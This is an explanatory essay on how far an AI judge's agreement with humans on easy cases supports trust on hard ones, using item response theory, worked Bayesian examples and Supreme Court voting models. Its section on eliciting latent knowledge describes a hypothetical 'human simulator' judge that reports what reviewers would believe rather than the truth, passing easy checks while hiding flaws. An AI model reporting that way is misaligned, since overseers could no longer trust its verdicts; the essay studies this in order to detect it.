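# How much agreement on easy cases should raise trust in an AI judge on hard cases

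## AI judges, agreement scores and the theory of test items

An AI judge is an AI model, usually a large language model, that gives verdicts or scores on the work or conduct of others. Some judges grade one answer at a time, sometimes against a reference answer. Some compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Others check what another model has written or done and flag anything that breaks a rule. Developers use judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and they usually justify this by showing that the judge agrees with people on a sample of cases. Most cases in such samples are easy. Item response theory, the mathematics behind many school and university admission exams, can help determine how much agreement on easy cases should raise trust in the judge's verdicts on hard ones, because this is partly a question about tests.

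An early study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), shaped much of the current practice. OpenAI's GPT-4 compared six chat models' answers to 80 open-ended questions, and its choices were checked against about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the voters agreed with one another 81% of the time. GPT-4's agreement with the voters ranged from 70% when the two models were about equally good to nearly 100% when one was much better, so a sample with more pairs of unequal models would have produced a higher average from the same judge.

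### Why validation stays with easy cases

An item is one case given to a judge for a verdict. An easy case is an item on which nearly all competent judges give the same verdict. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to validate an AI judge. Several people rate each item, and the evaluators merge the ratings into one reference label and count how often the judge's verdict matches it. This procedure makes sense if every item has one correct rating.

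A typical check comes from *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' memory. Its annotators saw the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and only had to mark the model's answer right or wrong. At least two people labelled each of 300 answers, with a third settling disputes, and the judge matched the final label 92.67% of the time. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 items with three human ratings each, and there too the human raters largely agreed with each other.

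Validation ends up biased toward easy cases, even if nobody intends it, because reliable labels are easiest to get there. When an item has an answer key, someone can label it reliably in a minute. When an item is difficult, someone first has to find the right answer, which may take a scarce expert a day. When people disagree on principle, hiring more of them documents the disagreement without settling it.

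### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

Agreement is how often, or how closely, a judge's verdicts match the reference labels. The raw percentage can mislead when one verdict is common. Suppose a person reads 100 chatbot replies and marks 95 safe and 5 unsafe. The judge also marks 5 unsafe, but a different 5. The two agree on 90 of the 100 replies, even though the judge missed every unsafe one. Two raters who each labeled 95% of the replies safe at random, without reading them, would agree on average on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them.

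Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e the agreement that the two raters' overall habits would produce by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. In the example κ is (0.900 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), about −0.05.

In *AdversaBench* (2026), which uses judges to confirm that an attack has made a language model fail, two judges agreed on 87% of cases, but their kappa was −0.05 because both gave the verdict "fail" almost every time. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge that looked for rule violations in other models' replies agreed with six human annotators at almost the same rate, 86.7%, but with a kappa of 0.71, close to the 0.76 that the annotators reached with one another. A kappa near zero does not prove that a judge is incompetent, since the sample may have held too few of the rare verdicts to tell.

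Kappa also needs careful interpretation. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found that on MT-Bench, the question set from Zheng and colleagues' study, a judge with 85% raw agreement has a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. If the three verdicts (first answer better, second better, tie) are about equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The raw figure leaves out the items that people called a tie, whereas kappa apparently includes them. On the same assumption, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to roughly 65% agreement, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues got for GPT-4 once they counted ties. So a good part of the gap comes from leaving close calls out of the raw figure.

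Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha corrects agreement for chance, but it works with any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can be low even when raters' scores are close. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators scored legal reasoning about human-rights cases on five-point scales. Their scores were within one point of each other 87 to 91% of the time, yet their alpha for comprehensiveness was 0.09. Scores will often fall within a point of each other by chance if everyone mostly uses the same two or three.

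Neither coefficient accounts for the choice of reference label. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, scored 1,600 news summaries with one judge and compared its scores with two sets of human ratings. The average correlation was 0.55 with a panel of three experts and 0.04 with a panel of five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker predicted the rest of the panel rather well (about 0.62), so they were not answering at random but tracking something else. Agreement also cannot reveal an error that both sides share. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, points out that if two judges both favour whichever answer comes first, that shared bias increases their agreement.

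### What "hard" can mean

People call a case hard for at least three reasons, any of which can occur without the others. A difficult case, such as a program with a subtle bug, has a right answer that many judges miss. A contested case is one on which informed people disagree, so it may have no single right verdict. For instance, whether a remark is toxic can depend on the cultural setting. In a high-stakes case, a wrong verdict does serious harm, even if the right one is easy to reach.

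Some verdicts are easy even when the stakes are high, as they are when a chatbot replies to a user who shows signs of psychosis. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared the majority vote of three AI judges on such replies with a human consensus. Kappa was 0.97 on the criterion "No Referral" but 0.34 on "Embellishes". The overall kappa of 0.74 is therefore a poor guide to agreement on either criterion.

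Difficult cases are easy to confuse with contested ones because human raters disagree on both. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists the usual causes of disagreement among human annotators: untrained or unsuitable raters, unclear guidelines, or a task that is subjective by nature. Only the last makes a case contested in the sense used here. The consensus level, meaning how far human raters agree on an item, is therefore only a clue to what kind of case it is. Consensus levels also vary widely between collections of items. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted the items of software-engineering benchmarks by consensus level and found that the low-consensus group made up 3 to 12% of one benchmark and nearly half of another.

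Cases that are easy for people can be hard for an AI judge. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model responses almost identically, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. Where the study's two AI judges depart far from those ratings, noise among the people is unlikely to be the main reason. A judge's agreement with people can also vary widely within a single task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts and reached a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators on the ordinary ones. On concepts that the researchers had altered, kappa fell to 0.24, a drop that nobody could have predicted from the first score.

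### From a school test to a curve

Stemler and Naples (2021), in *Rasch Measurement v. Item Response Theory*, ask whether students who "receive the same score on a test" know the same amount. Two pupils might each get 12 of 20 sums right, one by solving the twelve easiest and the other by missing several easy ones but solving several of the hardest. A third pupil, at another school, might also score 12 out of 20, but on a harder test. The raw score doesn't distinguish between the three. Item response theory replaces it with a model of each response, based on the pupil's ability and the item's own properties.

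The simplest version is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. The probability that a pupil passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))),

where θ is the pupil's ability and b the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. Only the distance between them matters. A pupil whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time; one unit higher, 73% of the time; three units higher, 95%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* draws out two consequences. The ratio of two pupils' odds of passing is the same on every item, so examiners can compare pupils who sat different papers, provided they have placed the items on a common scale. And the number of right answers holds everything the test can reveal about ability, so that the first two pupils above come out equal.

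The two-parameter model drops the idea that all items separate pupils equally well:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The new parameter a is the item's discrimination. Plotted against ability, the chance of passing forms a stretched-out S. It is almost flat near 0 for weak pupils, climbs through one half where θ = b, and flattens again just under 1. Changing b shifts the curve left or right, while changing a alters how steeply it climbs. With a = 0.5, a pupil one unit above the difficulty passes 62% of the time and a pupil one unit below passes 38% of the time; with a = 2, the figures are 88% and 12%. Curves with different slopes cross, so an item can be the easier of two for weak pupils and the harder for strong ones. Right answers on highly discriminating items now count for more, so the first two pupils may receive different ability estimates after all.

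A judge that picks the better of two answers by tossing a coin is right half the time, so its curve should level off at 0.5 on the left rather than at 0. Adding a third parameter, for guessing, can set that floor.

These models were developed for human testing, but according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, both also fit AI benchmark data well. The simpler model's assumption that all items have equal discrimination does not always hold. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted both models to eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight.

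### How much one answer reveals

Information is how much one response to an item narrows the estimate of ability, at a given ability. In the two-parameter model it equals

I = a²P(1 − P).

A response is more useful when the chance of passing changes quickly with ability, as measured by the slope of the curve, aP(1 − P). It is less useful when the outcome is noisy, and the variance of a single pass-or-fail outcome is P(1 − P). Dividing the squared slope by the variance gives the information formula, a²P(1 − P).

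The product P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when P is one half. At P = 0.99 it is 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of that. An examiner who is almost sure that a pupil will pass learns almost nothing from watching it happen. When P reaches 1, the item gives no information. Before fitting anything, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues deleted every item on which all their models scored the same, since such items cannot distinguish one model from another. Information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total, so a long run of easy agreements can still give less precision than its length suggests.

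High discrimination makes a very easy item even less informative about a strong pupil, because it concentrates the item's information near the item's difficulty. An item with a = 2 gives four times as much information as one with a = 1 about a pupil right at its difficulty, but less than a quarter as much about a pupil three units above.

### What the model takes for granted

The arithmetic holds only under certain assumptions, and AI judges may violate each of them. One assumption is that all the items measure a single trait. If spotting false statements and weighing moral reasons are separate skills, a judge's record on the first does not establish how well it does the second, however many items it passed.

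It also assumes that responses are independent given that trait, so once ability is known, success on one item should not change the odds of success on another. Stanford AIMS Lab gives shared context as a common reason this assumption fails, as when several questions are about the same reading passage. A judge that has learned one useful cue, such as that longer answers tend to be better, may pass a hundred items by relying on it, and those passes are then closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred.

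The third assumption is that an item's difficulty and discrimination are the same for everyone tested. Psychometricians call it differential item functioning when equally able members of two groups have different chances of answering the same item correctly. People and language models can be treated as two such groups, and they are not obviously similar. An evaluator who picks validation items because people find them easy, and then interprets the judge's success as if they were equally easy for models, relies on this assumption without testing it.

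### Two places for the judge

In these models, the test-taker can be an AI judge. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models grade students' short science answers. Each student answer is an item, and a language model passes it when its grade matches the experts' label. θ is the language model's grading ability, and b is how hard the answer is to grade. They estimate b from the language models' errors, not people's. Answers to the same question have a lot in common, which undermines the independence assumption, so they add a term for each language model's particular strength or weakness on that question.

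The judge can also be treated as the measuring instrument, like the exam paper in test theory. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) let θ be the quality of the text being judged, while a and a set of thresholds, one for each step of the rating scale, describe the judge's prompt. They then alter the prompt with typing errors, stray line breaks or synonyms and check whether the measurements stay stable. This first stage has the advantage of needing no human labels, but without them a judge that consistently rewarded the wrong quality could pass. Only the second stage compares the judge with human ratings.

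Treating the AI judge as the test-taker is the more natural arrangement for assessing trust in hard cases, because it puts the judge, the easy items and the hard items on one scale. But it needs a right answer for every item. On a contested case, a "pass" may mean only that the judge agreed with whoever supplied the label. The trait behind the verdict is then better understood as the judge's position on a disputed question of value, which is how political scientists model court votes.

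## A worked example: 200 easy agreements and one difficult case

Suppose an AI judge reviews changes to a program and gives one verdict on each: safe or unsafe. With only two possible verdicts, the response curve has its floor at 0.5:

P = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

Here P is the chance that the judge's verdict matches the reference label, and every item has a discrimination of 1. The judge is either strong (θ = 2) or weak (θ = 0), and an evaluator initially considers the two equally likely. The evaluator has 200 easy items (b = −3) and wants to know how the judge will do on one difficult item (b = 2). To begin with, all the reference labels are correct and the items are independent given ability.

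### What the agreements are worth

A strong judge agrees with the label on an easy item with probability 0.9967, and a weak one with probability 0.9763. Agreement is therefore 1.021 times as probable if the judge is strong as it is if the judge is weak. This number is the likelihood ratio, and it means that one easy agreement raises the odds that the judge is strong by about 2%. The ratios of independent items multiply, so 200 agreements in a row raise the odds from even to about 62 to 1, which is a 98% probability that the judge is strong.

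Even a strong judge agrees with the label on the difficult item only 75% of the time, because its ability equals the item's difficulty. A weak judge agrees 56% of the time. The agreement rate the evaluator expects is the average of these two figures, weighted by the probability that the judge is strong or weak.

| Easy agreements in a row | Odds that the judge is strong | Expected agreement on the difficult item |
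|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.655 |
| 50 | 2.8 to 1 | 0.700 |
| 100 | 7.9 to 1 | 0.729 |
| 200 | 62 to 1 | 0.747 |
| 400 | about 3,900 to 1 | 0.750 |

The first 200 easy agreements raise the expected agreement on the difficult case by about nine percentage points, and the next 200 raise it by a third of a point. Further easy agreements can't raise it above 0.75, because even a judge we knew to be strong would miss a quarter of difficult items like this one.

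Adding a third kind of judge does not remove the limit. Suppose this judge has θ = 4 and would get the difficult item right 94% of the time. It agrees on an easy item with probability 0.9995, compared with 0.9967 for the strong judge. If the odds between these two start even, 200 agreements move them to only 1.8 to 1 in favor of the third judge. The agreements nearly rule out the weak judge, but they barely separate the strong judge, which gets the difficult item right 75% of the time, from the third.

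Agreement on one difficult item has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.56, or 1.34, so it provides about as much evidence as 14 easy agreements. The gap is larger when measured by information, which even with the floor is the squared slope divided by P(1 − P). At θ = 2, the difficult item's information is 0.083 and an easy item's is 0.0033, a ratio of about 25. The 200 easy items together leave a standard error of 1.2 on a strong judge's ability, about the same as eight difficult items would.

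For a weak judge, by contrast, an easy item is more informative than the difficult one. At θ = 0 an easy item carries about 0.022 units of information and the difficult one 0.011, because a weak judge is close to guessing on the difficult item. Easy items are therefore a sensible way to screen out incompetent judges, but a poor way to measure how good a competent judge is.

All of this assumes the items are independent. If they fell into 20 groups of ten, and a judge that passed one item in a group would always pass the other nine, the odds would be 1.5 to 1 instead of 62 to 1.

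### Wrong labels

A perfect record is also the best case. A strong judge has only about a 51% chance of producing one over 200 easy items (a weak judge has less than 1%), so the evaluator should ask how much evidence to expect on average, slips included. This is simpler with natural logarithms of the likelihood ratios, which add up where the ratios themselves multiply. An agreement on an easy item adds 0.02065. A disagreement subtracts 1.958, enough to cancel about 95 agreements, because a strong judge disagrees only once in 300 items and a weak one about seven times as often. For a judge that is in fact strong, the expected evidence per easy item is

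0.9967 × 0.02065 − 0.00335 × 1.958 = 0.0140.

Over 200 items, that adds up to 2.8, equivalent to odds of about 17 to 1. The difficult item yields 0.078 on average, between five and six times as much as an easy one. This ratio is lower than the 14 for agreements alone because even a strong judge may well fail the difficult item.

If 2% of the reference labels are wrong, at random, a judge agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its chance of agreement is 0.98P + 0.02(1 − P). That chance is 0.9768 for the strong judge and 0.9572 for the weak one. The expected evidence per easy item falls by 60%, from 0.0140 to 0.0056, and 200 items now give odds of about 3 to 1.

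Wrong labels on 2% of items do so much damage because a strong judge stands out on easy items by rarely disagreeing with the labels. With perfect labels, the evaluator expects 0.7 disagreements in 200 items from a strong judge and 4.7 from a weak one. With 2% of labels wrong, the figures are 4.6 and 8.6, and the two kinds of judge will often produce similar counts. The difficult item loses much less of its expected evidence, which drops from 0.078 to 0.072, because disagreements on it were already common. Labels are likely to be worse on difficult items than on easy ones, but even if 10% of difficult items were mislabeled, a difficult item would still yield 0.049.

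These figures assume that the evaluator knows about the wrong labels and allows for them. An evaluator who takes every label to be correct will still see four or five disagreements from the strong judge on average, but will count the full 1.958 against it for each one. The average result over 200 items is then odds of nearly 160 to 1 that the strong judge is weak.

Label errors can also be systematic. *Joint Item Response Models for Manual and Automatic Scores* (2025) simulated exams in which an automatic scorer misclassified some answers. The ability estimates were practically unbiased when the scorer's errors ran equally in both directions, but the standard two-parameter model overestimated ability by about 0.3 units when the scorer passed too many wrong answers. For an AI judge, the equivalent of this one-sided error is a mistake it shares with the people who supplied the labels.

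### Careless slips and a ceiling below 1

The same distortion arises when the label is right and a strong test-taker slips. *Gibbs-Slice Sampling Algorithm for Estimating the Four-Parameter Logistic Model* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) lists anxiety, carelessness, distraction and misreading among the reasons able examinees miss questions they should get right. An AI judge could fail an easy item because the input was oddly formatted or the evaluator's software failed to read its verdict. The ordinary models put a very able test-taker's chance of passing a very easy item at almost 1, so under them a failure can only mean that the test-taker is less able than it seemed.

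Jian, Dai and Deng (2021), in *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*, give an example with ten items, ranging in difficulty from −4 to 4. One imaginary pupil passes the five easiest and fails the rest. Another has the same record but also misses the easiest item. In a model where guessing gives every pupil at least a 0.2 chance of a correct answer, the first pupil's estimated ability is −0.22 and the second's is −1.64, so one slip lowers the estimate by 1.4 units. Missing the fifth item instead, which is close to the pupil's level, lowers the estimate only to −1.00. Allowing for guessing makes the slip on the easiest item lower the estimate more, because lucky guesses can explain the pupil's successes on harder items but not that failure.

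The remedy is a fourth parameter, d, which sets a ceiling on the chance of passing. With c for the floor, the curve becomes

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

*An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model* (Barton and Lord, 1981) introduced this ceiling, d. With d = 0.95, even the most able pupil fails one very easy item in twenty, so a single failure on such an item is weak evidence about ability. In the example from Jian and colleagues, a ceiling of 0.95 puts the pupil who got every easy item right at −0.13 and the one who missed the easiest at −0.19, a difference of only 0.06. A ceiling doesn't help every pupil who makes a mistake, though. One who missed the third-easiest item gets a lower estimate with the ceiling (−1.82) than without it (−1.44).

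For the yes-or-no judge, a ceiling of 0.98 and random errors in 2% of labels both change the curve to 0.5 + 0.48/(1 + exp(−(θ − b))). An evaluator can therefore use one parameter for both problems, but can't tell from the agreement record alone whether the judge slipped or the label was wrong, so someone has to reread the item.

The choice of ceiling can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a judge agrees with 197 of the 200 easy labels (98.5%). Without a ceiling, its three disagreements make the odds about 6 to 1 that it is weak. With a ceiling of 0.98, the same record makes the odds about 9 to 1 that it is strong.

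Psychometricians have disagreed about whether the extra parameter is worth adding. Barton and Lord found that it improved the fit on only two of their four data sets and generally left students' ability estimates unchanged. Interest revived decades later, partly because of computerised adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the student's earlier answers. Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, showed that early mistakes on such tests can cause able students to be considerably underestimated even over 45 items, whereas lucky early guesses by weak students distort their estimates much less. Adding a ceiling to the model reduced the problem. According to Jian and colleagues, however, Green argued in 2011 that the supposed bias came from selective analysis of the data. There is little evidence so far for a ceiling in AI models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues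 tried adding one when they fitted their eight safety benchmarks, and it did not improve the fit on any of them on their main measure.

These findings conflict with the worked example less than they appear to. Most questions on an ordinary exam are near the student's level, so one careless slip has little effect among many informative answers. A judge's validation sample may consist almost entirely of items far below its level, in which case the few disagreements largely determine the result. An evaluator with such a sample should at least compute the result with and without a ceiling, and distrust any conclusion that depends on whether the ceiling is included.

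### When hard cases call on a second trait

So far we have assumed that one ability determines how the judge does on both the easy items and the difficult one. Suppose instead that the easy items test whether the judge can spot an error in the lines a programmer changed, while the difficult one tests whether it can work out how the change will affect code elsewhere. These may be separate abilities, in which case how well the first predicts the second across judges depends on their correlation, r.

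This example assumes that the two traits follow a joint normal distribution across judges, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the evaluator knows that a judge's first trait is +1.5, the best estimate of its second is 1.5r, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the traits. The estimate is closer to average than the judge's first trait because part of what makes a judge good at the easy items doesn't help with the hard ones.

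The table shows the results for three correlations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured two of them, 0.01 and 0.65, between traits of language models on safety benchmarks, and the third, 0.3, lies between them. The last column expresses what the evaluator has learned about the second trait as an equivalent number of difficult items, each matched to the judge's level and providing 0.083 units of information, as before.

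| Correlation r | Best estimate of second trait | Standard deviation | Chance that it is above average | Chance that it is at least +1.5 | Difficult items worth about as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.00 | 51% | 7% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 68% | 14% | 1 |
| 0.65 | 0.975 | 0.76 | 90% | 24% | 9 |

If the correlation between skill on easy cases and skill on hard cases is 0.01, the evaluator knows no more about the judge's skill on hard cases than before the test. At 0.3, which many people would call a real relationship, a judge in the top 7% on easy cases is more likely than not to be above average on hard ones, but the evaluator would have learned about as much from a single well-chosen difficult item. Even at 0.65, the chance that the judge is as good on hard cases as on easy ones is about one in four.

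This assumes perfect knowledge of the first trait, which would take an endless supply of easy items. A finite sample leaves more uncertainty. Adding easy items can bring the standard deviation closer to √(1 − r²) but not below it, so the correlation matters more than the sample size. To estimate the correlation, evaluators have to test multiple judges on both easy and hard items, which means getting reliable labels for at least some hard cases.

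### Judges that are identical on every easy case

Correlations describe a population of judges. An evaluator may face a worse problem with a single judge, when two quite different accounts of how it reaches its verdicts predict the same verdict on every easy case. Each easy agreement is then equally probable under both accounts, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The combined ratio for all 200 agreements is also 1, and adding more easy cases would not change it.

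Paul Christiano described a case of this kind in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). A language model has learned to predict both English and French text, and people who know no French want it to answer questions about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar in a textbook and its answers about the literal meaning of words in a dictionary, but they can't check its answers about tone, such as whether a speaker sounds angry or sad. The model must have learned something about tone, since tone helps predict which words come next. The question is whether training the model until its answers on grammar and literal meaning are accurate will also make it report what it has learned about tone.

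The AI judge might have learned to answer accurately, or it might have learned to give whatever answer its questioners would find convincing. On grammar and literal meaning, the convincing answer is the accurate one, because the questioners can look it up. On tone, a convincing answer can be wrong without anyone in the room noticing.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, makes the contrast more exact. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show, and its reporter answers people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers train the reporter on simple situations in which people can be sure what happened. This training could produce a "direct translator", which puts what the predictor has worked out about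 the vault into human terms, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and answers accordingly. The two give the same answers in training, where people are never fooled. If a thief later replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

The code-reviewing judge could be of either type. Its verdict of "safe" might mean that the change is safe or that a competent reviewer would think so. Nearly every competent reviewer gets easy cases right, so the two meanings coincide there. Validating only on items where reviewers agree and are right therefore excludes every item that could distinguish the two types. In item response theory terms, the remaining items do not discriminate between the two types, however well they discriminate between strong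 and weak judges.

Wrong labels make matters worse. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the people who label the data ever make a mistake, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies the mistake. Validation against wrong labels favours it too. Suppose that 2% of the labels are wrong because reviewers misjudged the change, that a truthful judge is always right, and that a simulator always matches the reviewers. The truthful judge has a 98% chance of agreeing with each label, while the simulator is certain to agree. A run of 200 agreements then favours the simulator by about 57 to 1. The same record favoured a strong judge over a weak one by a similar ratio, 62 to 1, so the judge is very probably competent, but its skill may be in predicting what reviewers will say.

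To separate the two types, an evaluator needs items that reviewers get wrong but for which someone else knows the truth. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator knows what really happened and can therefore supply the labels. For the code judge, a programmer could plant a flaw that reviewers tend to miss. One such item can be better evidence than any number of easy ones, because a truthful judge would report the flaw and a simulator of ordinary reviewers would not. But a judge could also simulate an exceptionally careful reviewer who checks for every trick a person might think of. That judge would pass all the planted items and fail only on flaws beyond human understanding, which no human programmer can plant.

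### What training makes likely

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the evaluator's prior odds unchanged, but those odds need not be even. If the evaluator had good reason to think that training produces truthful judges four times as often as simulators, they could be 80% confident that the judge is truthful both before the first easy item and after the last. That confidence would come entirely from what the evaluator knows about training.

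One reason for favouring the truthful judge is that it may be simpler. Christiano and colleagues observe that a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator only needs to find where the predictor represents a few human concepts. A training method that penalises complexity might therefore favour the translator. Their counterexample is a predictor whose model of the world is very large and uses alien concepts, perhaps atoms and fields. The further these concepts are from human ones, the more complex the translator has to be, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so eventually the simulator is simpler.

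They find penalising computing time more promising. A simulator has to reason through the human picture of the world to answer even one question, whereas a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. This could still fail if the training questions are easy enough for a simulator to answer with little computation, and those are the questions people can label. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses further proposals, including one to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses this state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories consistent with the footage. Its answers vary as required but are no more truthful.

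The Alignment Research Center wanted a method that works in the worst case, so it rejected a proposal if it found one conceivable failure. Someone deciding how far to trust a particular judge needs to know how probable the failure is, which these counterexamples don't establish. They do show that the preference for truthful judges isn't guaranteed, and that it may weaken as models' representations of the world become harder for people to follow.

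Opinions about the probability differ widely. Christiano doubted that training on grammar and literal meaning alone would produce accurate answers about tone. He was more hopeful about also training the model to give answers about tone that are at least plausible and consistent with its other answers. Each added check rules out more ways of answering badly, but telling the truth may still not be the easiest way to pass them all. A commenter put the chance of a negative result at over 80%, and argued that a model could pass the checks while being completely accurate, often inaccurate or anything in between. Christiano replied that staying coherent under questioning takes a lot of work and requires a model to understand what people mean by the terms. He also thought truthfulness was more likely to carry over for reports than for decisions, because translating what a model knows into human language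 is the same task everywhere, while good decisions don't share a pattern like that. If he is right, agreement with a judge on easy cases is better evidence about its verdicts on hard questions of fact than on hard questions about what someone ought to do.

Experiments that train models on easy items and test them on difficult ones can replace some of this guesswork with measured rates, at least when experts can label the difficult items. For items that nobody can label, the evaluator still has to assume that training works the same way.

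## US Supreme Court votes: what unanimous cases leave unknown

Able, honest judges can still disagree. The nine justices of the US Supreme Court read the same briefs and statutes and often reach opposite results. Nobody has an answer key for these cases, so political scientists use item response theory to estimate each justice's position rather than their ability.

### A model with no right answers

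Martin and Quinn (2002), in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, estimated the positions of the 29 justices who served between 1953 and 1999. Their model places everything on one line. Each justice has a preferred point on it, θ. Each case offers two outcomes, which are also points on the line: x_a if the Court affirms the lower court's decision and x_r if it reverses it. A justice likes an outcome less the further it is from θ, and the loss grows with the square of the distance. After adding some random noise, ε, the difference in appeal between reversing and affirming is

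z = α + βθ + ε, where α = x_a² − x_r² and β = 2(x_r − x_a).

The justice votes to reverse when z is above zero.

This is the two-parameter model again. β is the discrimination, which is large when the two outcomes are far apart. The dividing point, −α/β, takes the place of difficulty. It lies halfway between the two outcomes, and a justice at that point is equally likely to vote either way. Unlike on a normal exam, the discrimination can be negative, because reversing is the conservative outcome in some cases and the liberal one in others.

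The same model works for legislatures. Clinton and Jackman (2009) restate a version they developed with Rivers in 2004, in which each roll call is a choice between a "yea" position and a "nay" position. The simpler Rasch model can also be used. In *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation*, the parameter that measured a pupil's ability instead measures how liberal or conservative a legislator or justice is.

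None of these versions treats a vote as correct. Even the direction of the line is arbitrary, since multiplying all the parameters by −1 fits the votes equally well. Martin and Quinn had to set the direction by assuming rough starting positions for some well-known justices. On their scale, William Douglas is at −6.7 and Clarence Thomas is at 3.9, but neither score is better.

Those figures assume that justices never change their positions. Martin and Quinn let positions change from term to term, and estimated that Harry Blackmun began well to the right of center and retired well to the left of it. A justice's measured position can therefore go out of date.

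### What a unanimous vote is worth

Martin and Quinn used 3,450 cases and dropped every unanimous one, because such cases "contribute no information to the likelihood". This is because they had to estimate each case's dividing point from the same votes as the justices' positions. If all nine justices vote to reverse, the best-fitting dividing point is infinitely far to one side, where any justice would reverse, so every possible arrangement of the nine explains the result equally well. Martin and Quinn also suspected that unanimity often comes from concern for the Court's legitimacy, which their model leaves out.

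A nearly unanimous case with a known dividing point does carry some information, but very little. Suppose the chance of a "yes" vote is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5(θ − b))),

where b is the dividing point and 1.5 the discrimination. We want to know whether a justice is a liberal at −1.5 or a conservative at +1.5.

| Dividing point | Chance that the liberal votes yes | Chance that the conservative votes yes | Likelihood ratio of a yes vote |
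|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 99.88% | 99.999% | 1.001 |
| 0 | 9.5% | 90.5% | 9.5 |

About 1,900 yes votes of the first kind provide as much evidence as one of the second. The Court now issues roughly 20 to 25 unanimous decisions a term, so collecting that many votes would take around 80 to 100 years.

The number of votes needed depends heavily on how lopsided the case is. With the dividing point at −3, only 23 votes would be needed, but the liberal would vote no about one time in ten, too often for the case to be called unanimous. A no vote in the case at −6 would be strong evidence, favoring the liberal by 90 to 1, but even the liberal would cast one only about once in 850 such cases. Averaged over both possible votes, the contested case provides between 440 and 1,700 times as much evidence as the case at −6, depending on which kind of justice is voting.

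The gap is much larger than in the ability example, where agreeing on one difficult item counted as much as agreeing on 14 easy ones. The gap is larger partly because these near-unanimous cases are further from the judges, and partly because votes on values have no floor at 0.5.

So to learn an AI judge's position, an evaluator needs cases that divide people, but may not need many. The cases should divide people at different points along the line. Martin and Quinn located moderates most precisely because more of the Court's cases split the justices near the middle. The standard error was 0.04 for Blackmun, a moderate, and 0.6 for Douglas, who was at one extreme. A set of moderately contested cases could show that an AI judge is extreme without showing how extreme.

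### Agreement rates with and without unanimous cases

*The Statistics (2025)*, the Harvard Law Review's annual count, covers 58 full opinions from the term that began in October 2024. It counts 19 of them (33%) as unanimous, meaning that every justice joined the Court's opinion and none accepted only the result. *Final Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* (Truscott and Feldman, 2025) counts a case as unanimous if no justice fully dissented. It reports 42%, close to the average of 44.5% since 2005. Most of the difference comes from the definitions. The Harvard figure rises to 43% if it includes the six cases in which nobody dissented but at least one justice did not fully support the reasoning.

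The Harvard count also gives the share of cases in which each pair of justices joined the same opinion, both for all cases and for non-unanimous cases alone.

| Pair of justices | All cases | Without unanimous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts and Kavanaugh | 91% | 87% |
| Thomas and Alito | 88% | 82% |
| Sotomayor and Jackson | 86% | 79% |
| Roberts and Sotomayor | 66% | 49% |
| Thomas and Sotomayor | 45% | 18% |

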